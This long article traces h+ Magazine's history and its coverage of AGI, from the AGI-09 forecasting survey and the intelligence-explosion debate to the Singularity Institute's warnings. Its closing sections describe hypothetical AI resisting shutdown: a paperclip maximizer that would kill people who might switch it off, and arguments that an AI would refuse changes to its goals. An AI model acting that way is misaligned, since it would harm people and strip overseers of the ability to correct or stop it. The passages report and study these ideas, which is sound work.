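# h+ Magazine and its coverage of artificial general intelligence and AI risk

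## The magazine, its editors and its decline

h+ Magazine was a transhumanist publication that the non-profit Humanity+ launched in October 2008, with the American writer R.U. Sirius as its first editor. It began as a free quarterly in PDF and became a web-only publication in 2010. Over the next two years its site carried a long run of interviews and essays on artificial general intelligence, many of them by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who for at least part of that time also chaired Humanity+.

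### The ideas and organisations behind it

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and bounded intelligence. *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation* (Jeffrey, 2025) describes it as a philosophical worldview that has become a cultural movement. Its boundaries are vague. In an io9 interview soon after the magazine's launch, *Transhumanist Tech Is A Boner Pill That Sets Up a Firewall*, Sirius mentioned a friend who rejects the label as banal because, in the friend's view, anyone who wears glasses or takes birth control pills is already a transhumanist. Sirius said that people who do identify with the movement tend to defend everybody's right to choose almost any enhancement.

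The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded Humanity+ in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association. The organisation was changing its name in the autumn of 2008, and the magazine came out before the new website did.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system able to think and learn across domains as people do. Goertzel said in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3* that he introduced the term to distinguish such systems from "narrow" AI, which does particular things very well but cannot transfer that ability to anything else. Few researchers worked on AGI under that name in 2008, when the University of Memphis hosted the first full conference on it. Goertzel recalled in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that the AGI conferences brought together people who would otherwise have worked alone and gave the pursuit some legitimacy.

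The Singularity is a predicted point at which AI passes human intelligence and the future becomes very hard to foresee. Sirius, who credits the idea to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, says the new intelligences would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to worms. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the idea, bases his version on the accelerating pace of technology in general.

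The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a research non-profit built around the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to ensure that a superhuman AI would have goals that are good for people. Its circle and the magazine's overlapped a good deal. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) introduces Goertzel as a former director of research at the institute. Michael Anissimov, who wrote for the first issue of h+ and later edited the site, was the institute's media director and, according to a profile on World Transformed, helped conceive its Singularity Summit conferences in 2005. Most of the people who argued about the dangers of AGI in the magazine were colleagues or acquaintances.

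### The launch

Boing Boing (2008) ran the launch announcement on 16 October. In it, Humanity+ described a web-based quarterly covering efforts to slow or end ageing, enhance the body and brain, and control the genome and, last, the possibility of "a technological singularity brought on by AI". The next day, KurzweilAI's *h+ transhumanist magazine launched* (2008) reported that the publisher, James Clement, hoped to have a print version by the second or third issue and was aiming mainly at college-aged readers and young professionals.

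Sirius, whose real name is Ken Goffman, had been making similar magazines since 1984, when he started High Frontiers, a counterculture magazine with a strong interest in recreational drugs. It became Reality Hackers in 1988 and Mondo 2000 in 1989. As Mondo 2000, it was a glossy guide to virtual reality, smart drugs and cyberpunk, more anarchic than the later Wired. He left in 1993, and the transhumanists approached him around 2007. Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, recalls warning them at a meeting that he was no libertarian, but "a leftist with a libertarian streak". One of the men replied that he was the same, and another was unsure about the libertarian streak.

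His opening editorial in the first issue of H+ Magazine (2008) begins by describing how he told strangers he worked on a transhumanist webzine to see how they would react. Nobody understood him, including people at Google and Microsoft, although mentioning the Singularity occasionally produced "a glimmer of recognition". He used this to make the case for the magazine. He argued that new developments in genetics, computing, AI and medicine were arriving at about the same time and would affect one another, and that a public that encountered them one at a time would experience only a series of shocks. He saw transhumanism as a way of looking at them together.

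Sirius wrote in an addendum that Humanity+ paid for the magazine but did not necessarily share its opinions. He promised "dissenting views, darker visions, irreverent humor, and quirky observations" alongside transhumanist news and ideas. He kept the promise at least once, in the first issue's long interview with the novelist Charlie Stross, "The Reluctant Transhumanist", where Stross portrays the movement as full of socially dysfunctional libertarians. Sirius told io9 that Stross was about a decade behind, and that most transhumanists he met were moderate liberals.

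Sirius, its first editor, had his own doubts about the Singularity, which was central to the magazine's AGI coverage. When io9 asked him whether the Singularity was coming closer, he answered that many transhumanists did not believe in it at all and that he was "a bit on the skeptical side". He found Kurzweil's argument from the steady doubling of computing power self-consistent, but said no more in its favor.

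### What the first issue held

None of the 27 titles on the contents page mentions artificial intelligence or the Singularity. The main subjects are ageing and the body. The cover shows a computer-generated woman with a display in her contact lens and a telephone in her facial stud. Short items cover a strength-boosting bodysuit, a telephone for implanting under the skin, jewels for the eyeball and a headset that reads brain signals. Longer features cover memory, an artificial hippocampus and the biologist Aubrey de Grey, who proposed to treat ageing as seven kinds of damage and repair each one. The advertisers were the Life Extension Foundation and Alcor, a cryonics company.

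Anissimov's contribution fits this pattern. He had helped to conceive the Singularity Summit three years earlier, but his subject here was de Grey's programme.

The two pages under the heading "AI" carried an article by Goertzel, dated April 2008, on the iCub, a humanoid robot from a consortium with European Union funding. He began by complaining that humanoid robotics was moving very slowly even compared with AI software, "which isn't exactly zooming along". He blamed money and culture as well as engineering. Sony had dropped its Qrio robot, Honda's Asimo was still a side project, and neither governments nor universities were funding the field properly. He proposed open-source development, in which anyone may study and change a design. This had worked for the Linux operating system and the Firefox browser, but consumer hardware had proved harder because large manufacturers' economies of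 scale keep newcomers out. Goertzel still saw great potential for the method in humanoid robotics, an underfunded field he thought important to the future of humanity.

The iCub interested Goertzel because of its hands. Its designers had given the fingers and arms unusual freedom of movement because they favoured the theory that advanced human thought grows largely out of handling objects. Goertzel cautions that a robot playing the drums makes a nice video but proves little, and that the team had barely started on language, learning or abstract reasoning. The article does not discuss the possible dangers of such machines, and the closest it comes is a link to the Singularity Institute in the box of resources at the end.

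### Readers and critics

The first reviews were negative. Four days after the announcement, Pete Shanks wrote about the magazine on Biopolitical Times, the blog of the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of human genetic engineering. In *H+ ≈ Humanity+ ≈ Humanity Plus ≈ WTA ≈ Extropy (etc.)*, Shanks (2008) complained that the oversized PDF was hard to read on a screen and "a real pain to print out". He called the contents "happy talk", citing an interview in which the journalist David Ewing Duncan describes altering the human germ line as inevitable, a matter of when and how. He saw the venture as the latest of several attempts to relaunch the same group of enthusiasts, and doubted that the middle of a financial crisis was the time "to rebrand fantasies from the 1990s".

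io9's *Can Futurism Escape the 1990s?* asked why the future h+ described looked almost exactly like the one people had predicted in 1992. Part of the answer was Sirius himself, but the larger part was that the predictions had not come true, so people kept moving the date back. Posthuman life had seemed just as close in the mid-1990s, which is evidence of how much people want it but little evidence that it will come. The article recommended planning for a plainer future, with cures for a few kinds of cancer and internet access for most of Africa.

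Sirius conceded part of the first charge. When io9 asked why he emphasised the coolness of the future over its dangers, he replied that Humanity+ had hired him to emphasise transhumanism, and that anyone who wanted a magazine about coming crises could have hired him for that. He also pointed out that he had put the issue together some months before the economy collapsed. The second charge is harder to judge as a whole, because io9 groups implanted telephones, endless life and AI together as things that are always about to arrive, and a slow decade for longevity drugs is not evidence about the pace of machine learning.

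In the same interview, Sirius said that the PDF had received over 400,000 clicks and that the response was about 95 per cent positive. By March 2009, a press release published as Nanowerk's *h+ explores the area where our daily lives and science fiction are* (2009) was describing the figure as "400,000+ downloads". Both numbers come from the magazine itself. People who click on a free file may not read it, so the figure shows widespread curiosity but little more.

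### Five issues

Sirius expected the magazine to take over his life for a few years and guessed that the perfect h+ would emerge around the third issue. The magazine ran for five issues. The fullest record of them is *H+ (Magazine)*, a page on Anarchivism, a site that archives old magazines. According to that page, Sirius edited all five, and Betterhumans LLC replaced Humanity+ as publisher from the second issue. All five came out as PDFs. One also reached shops in print, though Anarchivism does not say which.

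The order of the magazine's 2009 issues is unclear. Anarchivism dates the second issue to "Fall 2009", the third to spring, the fourth to summer and the fifth to winter. The second issue's label must be a mistake, since Betterhumans announced it as the Spring Issue on 9 March 2009. That leaves two issues dated to the same spring, so either the third issue's label is also wrong or the two came out close together.

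According to Nanowerk's copy of the release, the second issue's theme was "Is The Future Cancelled", and the writers Howard Bloom and Douglas Rushkoff were among those who answered the question. The issue also included a feature called "Singularity 101 with Vernor Vinge". AI, which had been covered in a single robotics article in the first issue, now had a regular column, as did nanotechnology, biotechnology, neurological enhancement and body modification.

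In a 2023 conversation with the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of transhumanism, Sirius said that in 2007–2010 "you'd mostly hear about life extension and other enhancements", with immortality for those who wanted to get really far out. He recalled the idea of uploading minds into computers as "something very speculative". He was responding to Torres's claim that the movement puts trillions of imaginary future people ahead of the living, an idea he said he had not encountered much as editor of h+. The balance of subjects in the first issue fits his account, but the second issue suggests that the Singularity was rather more present than he recalls, at least as a topic that had to be explained to newcomers.

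### The relaunch, and who edited what

The magazine stopped on 1 June 2010. KurzweilAI's *H+ Magazine relaunches, published by Humanity+* (2010) reports that it came back on 20 July, with Humanity+ as publisher again and a plainer website. The magazine no longer produced complete issues and instead posted articles on the site one at a time. The relaunch opened with an interview with Yudkowsky and an article on the BP oil spill by Alex Lightman, then executive director of Humanity+. KurzweilAI gave no reason for the break.

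It is unclear when Sirius left. His editorship is usually dated from October 2008 to May 2010, which would mean he left just before the hiatus and turned to a history of Mondo 2000. But KurzweilAI reported in July that he would remain as editor and quoted him as excited to continue. Anarchivism also reports that he stayed on through the move to the web. The July notice deserves the most weight because it is the only account written at the time, but it records an intention, so he may have stayed for months or hardly at all. By June 2011 he was running his own transhumanist site, Acceler8or.

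Anarchivism names Anissimov, Rachel Haywire, Goertzel and "currently" Peter Rothman as chief editors after him, but gives no dates. Only Goertzel's time as editor can be dated even roughly. In March 2011 he described himself as co-editing the magazine, in an email interview for a Danish website that he posted on his blog (Goertzel (2011), in *Transhumanisten Interview*). In January 2012 the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn still called him its editor, in the record of an interview Goertzel had done with him for h+ (Joslyn (2012), in *Cliff Joslyn on the Global Brain*). Goertzel says only that he wrote or edited for the magazine "off-and-on" from 2008.

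The other editors' terms are harder to date. If Anarchivism's list is chronological, which nothing confirms, Anissimov and Haywire came between Sirius and Goertzel. They would then have edited the magazine between the summer of 2010 and the following spring, or shared the work with Goertzel after that. Haywire was an artist and writer who founded the Extreme Futurist Festival, a two-day convention of performers and technologists. Danaylov (2012), in *Rachel Haywire*, credits her with bridging the counterculture and academia, which would have suited a magazine founded by Sirius, but does not help date her editorship. Rothman probably came last, though the page that uses "currently" for his role is undated.

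### Goertzel's magazine

Goertzel told the Danish interviewer that he ran for the board of Humanity+, which its members elect, mainly to build connections between transhumanists and AI researchers. He became chairman at the suggestion of other board members. Formally the chairman only coordinates the board's votes, but Goertzel also helped with conferences, fundraising and the magazine. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, a June 2011 interview on the science news site PhysOrg, lists his other posts. He ran two companies, the AI firm Novamente and the bioinformatics firm Biomind, and led OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI. He also chaired the AGI conference series and advised the Singularity Institute.

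In late 2010 Goertzel decided to turn his running conversations with researchers into a series for h+. He would email a list of questions, reply to the answers over several exchanges, and edit the result into a single dialogue. He did most of the interviews in late 2010 and early 2011, and a few more in 2012, then collected them in *Between Ape and Artilect*. Goertzel (2013) states there that he updated some of the introductions but changed only the formatting of the dialogues, so the book is a good guide to what h+ readers saw. It is incomplete, however, as Joslyn's interview, for example, is missing from the table of contents.

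Goertzel estimates that between half and two thirds of the book's 26 chapters, or 13 to 17, are about AGI in some way. Two concern life extension, and the rest cover nanotechnology, surveillance, the "global brain" and transhumanist spirituality, though he admits that AGI tends to come up in those as well. AGI, which had two pages out of about forty in the first issue in October 2008, had become the main subject, and de Grey, the star of that issue, now appeared in a chapter called "Aging and AGI". The comparison is limited because the first issue was a whole magazine, while the book is one contributor's series, chosen by a man whose profession was AGI. The share of the site's content that dealt with AI in those years is unknown.

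Goertzel chose the guests for the series and edited the text while also chairing the organisation that published it and trying to build the technology under discussion. He did not hide any of this. He explains that most of the pieces are dialogues rather than interviews partly "because I like to talk too much" and partly because, unlike most reporters, he was an expert in the field. He thought the ideas important and poorly understood, and wanted people with different opinions on them to hear each other out. Several guests disagreed with him, as Anissimov did about the risks of superintelligence, but h+ readers in 2011 still encountered the AGI debate largely as Goertzel had framed it.

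### The end of regular publication

The last quarterly issue was for winter 2009. Goertzel's dialogues continued into 2012, and Rothman's editorship presumably came after that, but there is no record of how long the website kept publishing new articles, or how often. Humanity+'s *Conferences, Summits, Roundtables, Publications* still lists the magazine and an archive among what the organisation provides, but the listing does not show that anybody is still adding to the magazine. The 2008 launch notices contradict the page's statement that the magazine started "in glossy print".

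The causes of the decline are undocumented. No editor, including Sirius and Goertzel, is known to have explained why the quarterly stopped, why Betterhumans gave it up or why the site later went quiet.

Several people from h+ continued their work elsewhere. Sirius and Jay Cornell wrote an encyclopedia of transhumanism and the Singularity, published in 2015. Cornell had worked with Sirius at h+, according to Reason's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Transhumanism and the Singularity…*. Sirius also writes for Mindplex, an online magazine that published his conversation with Torres and where, in his words, Goertzel is "the captain of the ship". Mindplex looks like a natural successor to h+ because it involves Sirius and Goertzel and covers much the same subjects, but neither man is known to have called it one.

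## When human-level AI would arrive, and whether an intelligence explosion would follow

In February 2010, while Sirius was still its editor, h+ published the results of a survey about how soon human-level AI would arrive. In March 2011 it published an argument that human-level AI would probably lead to far more intelligent machines. Goertzel co-wrote both.

### The survey at AGI-09

In March 2009, 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington, answered questions about the future of their field. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported the highlights to h+ readers. Ben Goertzel wrote it with Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, and his own father Ted, a sociologist.

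They asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third grader, doing scientific work of Nobel Prize quality, and surpassing human intelligence. A machine passes the Turing test if it can hold a conversation well enough to be mistaken for a person.

Respondents gave a best guess for when each milestone would be reached, along with the dates by which they thought the chance would be 10, 25, 75 and 90 per cent. According to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, the median dates for the Turing test ranged widely, from 2020 for a 10 per cent chance to 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent.

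Respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would not come before the other milestones, but they agreed on little else about the order. One argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine capable of the science would have to hide its superiority in conversation. Another thought that a machine might pass a third-grade exam first, through better language processing and without a child's intelligence. A reader who discussed the chart in a blog post with the article's title, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), found it odd that 42 per cent (nine of the 21 respondents) expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years, while only 38 per cent (eight respondents) expected one to match a third grader by then.

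The researchers also asked respondents to imagine that AGI research received $100 billion a year. This changed the predictions by only a few years, though a typo in some questionnaires gave the sum as $1 billion, which makes the comparison less reliable. Many respondents thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. Several expected that so much funding would slow progress, since scholars would turn to administration and making money. Others pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded programme that had followed a single approach and failed. Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were sincere because the respondents stood to gain the most from extra funding.

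The researchers asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI to pass the Turing test were built by an open-source project, the US military or a company seeking profit. Four respondents put the chance above 60 per cent whoever built it. All but four gave different estimates for different builders. Some worried about the AGI itself and others about the people who would control it. Goertzel later cited the survey to defend his proposed AI Nanny, which would delay the Singularity.

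### What 21 conference-goers can show

Eleven of the 21 respondents were in academia, including six PhD students, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research. AI Impacts accepts that they were experts but thinks the conference probably selected heavily for optimism about when AGI would arrive. People who travel to an AGI conference already think the subject is worth their time. With only 21 respondents, one person's answer also changes a percentage by almost five points.

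Such a sample can show that some working researchers took near-term AGI seriously and that they disagreed about it. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the full version for the journal *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*, reported the disagreement first and concluded that near-term human-level AI deserved serious consideration. The h+ article went further and ended by claiming that belief in human-level AI just around the corner was no longer "a fringe belief", which a survey of the small community that held the belief cannot establish.

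The article cited two earlier polls for support. At the AI@50 conference in 2006, 41 per cent of a handpicked group of academics, most of whom did not work on AGI, said it would take more than 50 years for computers to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would never happen. In 2007 the futurist entrepreneur Bruce Klein ran a one-question online poll asking when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. Most of the 888 responses were dates within the next half century.

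The AGI-09 results agree with Klein's poll but not with the AI@50 poll, in which at most 18 per cent expected success within fifty years, although Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their results broadly agreed with both. Some of the gap comes from the wording, because "every aspect" of human intelligence is a stricter standard than conversation, but more of it probably comes from who answered. In their *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) got a median of 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI, close to the AGI-09 figure. They conceded that their group was also small and self-selected, and suggested that people who answer such surveys seem to think about the subject in much the same way.

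Larger samples also have problems. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers 352 researchers, about a fifth of those contacted, and their answers depended on how the question was worded. AI Impacts reports that this survey, taken in 2016, produced a median of at least 2056 when the question was about human-level AI in general and at least 2106 when it was about the automation of particular occupations.

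Experts do not always take their dates seriously. In the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018), the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley gave a range of 20 to 2,000 years. Goertzel named 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday, and joked that he would hold AGI back until then.

### How the survey has aged

The AGI-09 group's Turing-test forecast has held up better than its sample gave reason to expect. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then say which was which. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a humanlike character. That result came between the years by which the group put the chance of a machine passing at 10 per cent and 50 per cent, so the group,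 though supposedly optimistic, if anything expected this milestone slightly too late.

The AGI-09 researchers had, however, anticipated this kind of result. When participants asked which Turing test they should have in mind, the researchers steered them towards a one-hour version, because chatbots might game a five-minute one. The 2025 experiment therefore only partly matches the event whose date they were estimating. A single event also cannot confirm a forecast that gave the Turing test some chance of being passed in almost any decade of the century.

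The group did worse on methods. Respondents agreed strongly that combining many approaches would work better than relying on one, and more of them favoured probability theory than any other specific technique listed. Yet all current frontier models use the Transformer, a neural-network design, according to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A Transformer trained on enough text learns a wide range of skills that the respondents might have expected to need separate components.

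The doubts about money look weak for a related reason. Anthropic attributes most large-scale research progress to tools and resources, which determine how many experiments researchers can run and how fast. It counts the Transformer among a handful of real breakthroughs that came years apart, with researchers scaling up and fixing what broke in between. The respondents were right that somebody had to have the idea, but they underestimated how far money and computing power could then develop it, perhaps because in 2009 nobody had a method that improved so reliably with scale.

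### Good's argument and its starting condition

The survey left open what would happen after human-level AI arrived. On 7 March 2011 h+ published an answer by Goertzel and Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) takes its argument from the mathematician I.J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

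Loosemore and Goertzel set a lower starting point for the explosion than Good did. They thought it would begin with a human-level AGI that understood its own design well enough to improve it, when such a machine "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". A machine that could run a household would not qualify, because progress would still depend on how fast human researchers could think. In the article, they argued that an explosion would very probably follow if somebody built a qualified AGI, but not that anybody would build one.

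They measured its size in units of H, the general intelligence of a human, and took an explosion to mean a rise to 100H or 1,000H. At 1,000H, if the whole gain were in speed, a machine could go from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day, and a thousand years of science might arrive in one. (Einstein needed about nine years, which would come to roughly three days, but the point stands.)

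They were much less definite about how long it would take. An AGI might double its intelligence in two months or in five years, they wrote, and even a century-long climb to 1,000H would count as an explosion of sorts. Reaching 1,000H takes about ten doublings, which would take less than two years at two months each and half a century at five years each. The faster pace would overwhelm any government, while the slower one would leave time for several generations of policy. Much of what people fear or hope for from an explosion therefore depends on the doubling time, which the article leaves open.

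### The proposed bottlenecks

The article responds to a list of seven factors that might limit how fast an AI could improve itself. The futurist Anders Sandberg had posted it to the Extropy mailing list that January, after a workshop where people disagreed about that speed, and asked which factor would limit it most. Loosemore and Goertzel replied that none of them would stop an intelligence explosion.

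Loosemore and Goertzel argued that a working AGI would be so valuable to the software industry, finance and the military that it would attract heavy investment whatever the state of the economy, and that governments would race each other as they had in the Apollo years. They admitted that investment in AGI was weak in 2011, but thought it implausible that it would stay weak permanently.

Experiments were harder to dismiss as a bottleneck. An AGI that wanted faster chips would have to test materials, and some physical processes cannot be sped up. Loosemore and Goertzel answered that laboratories complain about the cost and scarcity of good scientists, not about the slowness of nature. It would be a strange coincidence, they argued, if science were short of good scientists and also already running experiments as fast as physics allows, so more intelligence should find quicker experiments. This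 is a good argument that experiments could run somewhat faster, but it gives no reason to expect the thousandfold speedup on which the article's conclusion depends.

The next worry was that an AGI might understand its own code and still find it too complicated to improve. They replied that it could then leave the code alone and move to hardware that ran a thousand times faster. They also expected an AGI to be better at programming than people are, but their argument did not depend on this.

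Hardware could slow the start of an intelligence explosion. Unlike a skilled person, a skilled AGI could be copied, so one expert could become a community of experts. If the first AGI needed a top supercomputer, though, its owners might manage hundreds of copies within a couple of years but probably not a million. Loosemore and Goertzel thought this would slow only the early phase, because hardware would get cheaper and the growing number of AGIs would help speed up that decline in cost.

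They considered bandwidth both between AGIs and within a single AGI. Communication between AGIs would rarely slow research that splits easily into separate tasks. Bandwidth within one AGI might matter more, because if every part of its working memory had to connect to every other part, doubling the number of parts would roughly quadruple the connections. But neurons exchange information only about once a millisecond, so a machine of similar design could speed up a great deal before this became a problem.

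They made nearly the same reply about light-speed delays, which limit how quickly distant parts of a machine can communicate. Replacing the brain's chemical signals with silicon and copper might speed it up 1,000 times, an estimate they called conservative. Light speed would be an obstacle only if evolution had settled on a design that silicon could barely improve on, and they saw no reason to expect that. They raised one objection themselves, that human intelligence might need quantum computing, and replied that there was no evidence for it and that it would only cause a delay while engineers built quantum computers.

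### Critics of the argument

The replies on software, bandwidth and light all amount to the claim that the same mind could run far faster on better hardware. Readers on LessWrong, a forum with many members interested in AI, criticized this point. The opening post of the LessWrong discussion *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* argued that faster hardware might not make it much easier to design the next generation of hardware. Chip design includes problems for which nobody knows an efficient exact method, such as finding the shortest route through many points. If the work doubles with every component added, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more components in the same time, because 2 to the power of 10 is about 1,000.

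This is a gap in the article, but a smaller one than it looks from the arithmetic. Engineers seldom need the perfect layout for a chip, and a good approximation often takes far less computation to find. The poster also said earlier discussions had made the barrier seem less serious, and mainly objected that Loosemore and Goertzel had not dealt with it.

A reply in the same thread seems to me more damaging to the article's case than the complexity argument.

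To raise its own clock speed, an AGI would have to invent faster hardware with the intelligence it already had. Human engineers do this now, and their progress is not considered an explosion. Extra thinking time would not give the AGI new data. Nanotechnology might make experiments quicker, but the AGI would first have to develop it through slow experiments.

Loosemore and Goertzel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* became a chapter of a Springer book in 2012, with a commentary by the futurist Peter Bishop. Bishop disputed the starting condition, an AGI that understands its own design. He argued that people do not understand the design of their own minds and might build an AGI without that understanding, for example as a large neural network, which has no readable program to explain its judgements. Such an AGI might understand itself no better than we do. Bishop also thought that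 AGIs would work in teams, and he complained that Loosemore and Goertzel never said how fast an explosion had to be. He added that if people do manage to create an AGI, the only known case of one intelligence creating another will have taken about 50,000 years.

That last comparison is unfair, since people spent almost none of the 50,000 years trying to build AI. The point about neural networks was good, and it applies to the systems companies later built. But it weakens the conclusion less than Bishop supposed, because an AI can help improve AI by writing code and running experiments without deeply understanding how it thinks.

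### The argument against the record

Loosemore and Goertzel pictured human researchers running a laboratory until a fully qualified AGI arrived. The actual change has been more gradual. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August. The share had been about 1 per cent in March. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL, AI collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

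The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26 per cent figure. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so Anthropic's product was assessing its own contribution. Even if the ratings are right, 26 per cent is a share of tasks and does not show how much faster research is going.

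METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the speed directly by sending staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with results ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

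A doubling of pace is well short of 100H, and it can have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of about 90 per cent to April 2024, around when companies turned to models trained to reason at length. Still, METR's finding is evidence for a modest form of the feedback that Good described, with people in charge of it.

The article was only partly right about the bottlenecks. Money arrived long before any AI met Loosemore and Goertzel's starting condition, and it helped to produce the systems that now do research. They were right about copying, as Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. But they were wrong to treat software as the difficult route and hardware as the easy one. In Anthropic's standard test, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4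 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The models' gains came from rewriting code, though Anthropic cautions that they do not translate into equal speed-ups of real training.

Sandberg's list also left out people. Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI does 90 per cent of research a thousand times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole goes just under ten times faster. To get near 1,000H, AI would have to do almost all of the research, including choosing which problems to work on, where Anthropic says large gaps remain.

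Even with full automation, progress would not speed up as much as thinking does, because experiments also need computing power. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that researchers would have to work about five times faster to double the overall pace of AI progress. If that relationship held at much higher speeds, which is a large assumption, thinking a thousand times faster would speed up progress about twentyfold. That would still transform the world, but it is far less than a thousand years of science in one year.

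The most important question now is whether the acceleration compounds. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely but does not rule one out, and it names chip production, electricity supply and the bandwidth of connections between machines among the possible causes. Sandberg's 2011 list included two of these, hardware and bandwidth.

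## How dangerous AGI would be: the dispute in the magazine's pages

Goertzel and the staff of the Singularity Institute agreed that a human-level AI would probably lead to machines far more intelligent than people, but they disagreed about whether anyone would survive. The institute held that such a machine would almost certainly kill everyone unless its designers first worked out a rigorous theory of how to give it good goals. Goertzel expected an AGI with a sensible design and a good upbringing to be benevolent. h+ published both views between 2010 and 2012, mostly as conversations between Goertzel and someone who disagreed with him.

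### Yudkowsky and the paper clips

The relaunched site opened in July 2010 with Anissimov's interview of Yudkowsky, his colleague at the institute. Its title began with "Simplified Humanism, Positive Futurism" and promised advice on keeping the universe from becoming paper clips. Kevin (2010), a LessWrong member, listed the eight questions in *Simplified Humanism, Positive Futurism* and noted that the forum's regulars would find the material basic. Anissimov asked about the institute's work and first ten years, Friendly AI, and why Yudkowsky was studying decision theory when most of the field preferred methods such as machine learning. Yudkowsky replied "up the chimney factor is a happy dance puppy" when Anissimov raised the common idea that rational people lack spontaneity.

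Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for people and stay good as it rewrites itself. He had been working on the idea for about a decade. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the architecture such a machine would need and analysed how its psychology would probably differ from ours.

The paper clips come from a thought experiment about an AI that lacks such goals. In it, a superintelligent machine's only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It has no reason to hate people, but it would kill them because their bodies and cities contain atoms it could use and because they might try to switch it off. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to calling such a machine a psychopath, because the word implies a departure from human norms, which never applied to it. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a comment below Kevin's post, advising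 readers to imagine "a ghostless device that maximizes paperclips". He was replying to a user called Clippy, who posted in character as a paper clip maximizer and had complained that the interview's title was inflammatory.

Anissimov asked why an AI that can rewrite itself would keep its original goals. The usual illustration is that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and knows what he would do after taking it. An AI that wants to help people should likewise reject any change to its code that would make it stop wanting to. Yudkowsky said there was an informal argument that most decision systems with coherent goals would preserve them, but that if he could prove it he "would know a great deal more than I do right now". A proof would need an exact account, from decision theory, of an agent that makes decisions about its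 own code. One reader pointed out that nobody yet had a satisfactory definition of a decision system.

Another reader, Wei Dai, doubted that an AI should always keep its goals. If some powerful being offered to help humanity enormously on condition that a Friendly AI became a paper clip maximizer, accepting would serve the AI's existing goals. Such offers are unlikely, however. The general argument for keeping goals also applies to bad ones. A machine that wanted paper clips would refuse to start caring about people, so its designers might have only one chance to get its goals right.

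### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel published his reply to the institute on his blog in October 2010 as "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". Singularity Hub ran it in November. There is no sign that h+ did, but much of what Goertzel later argued in the magazine draws on the essay. He defined the Scary Idea in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) as the proposition that an AGI not based on a rigorous theory of Friendliness is almost certain to kill all humans. He wrote the essay because the institute's supporters kept saying in comments on his blog that the institute had proved that OpenCog, his own project, would kill everyone if it reached human level.

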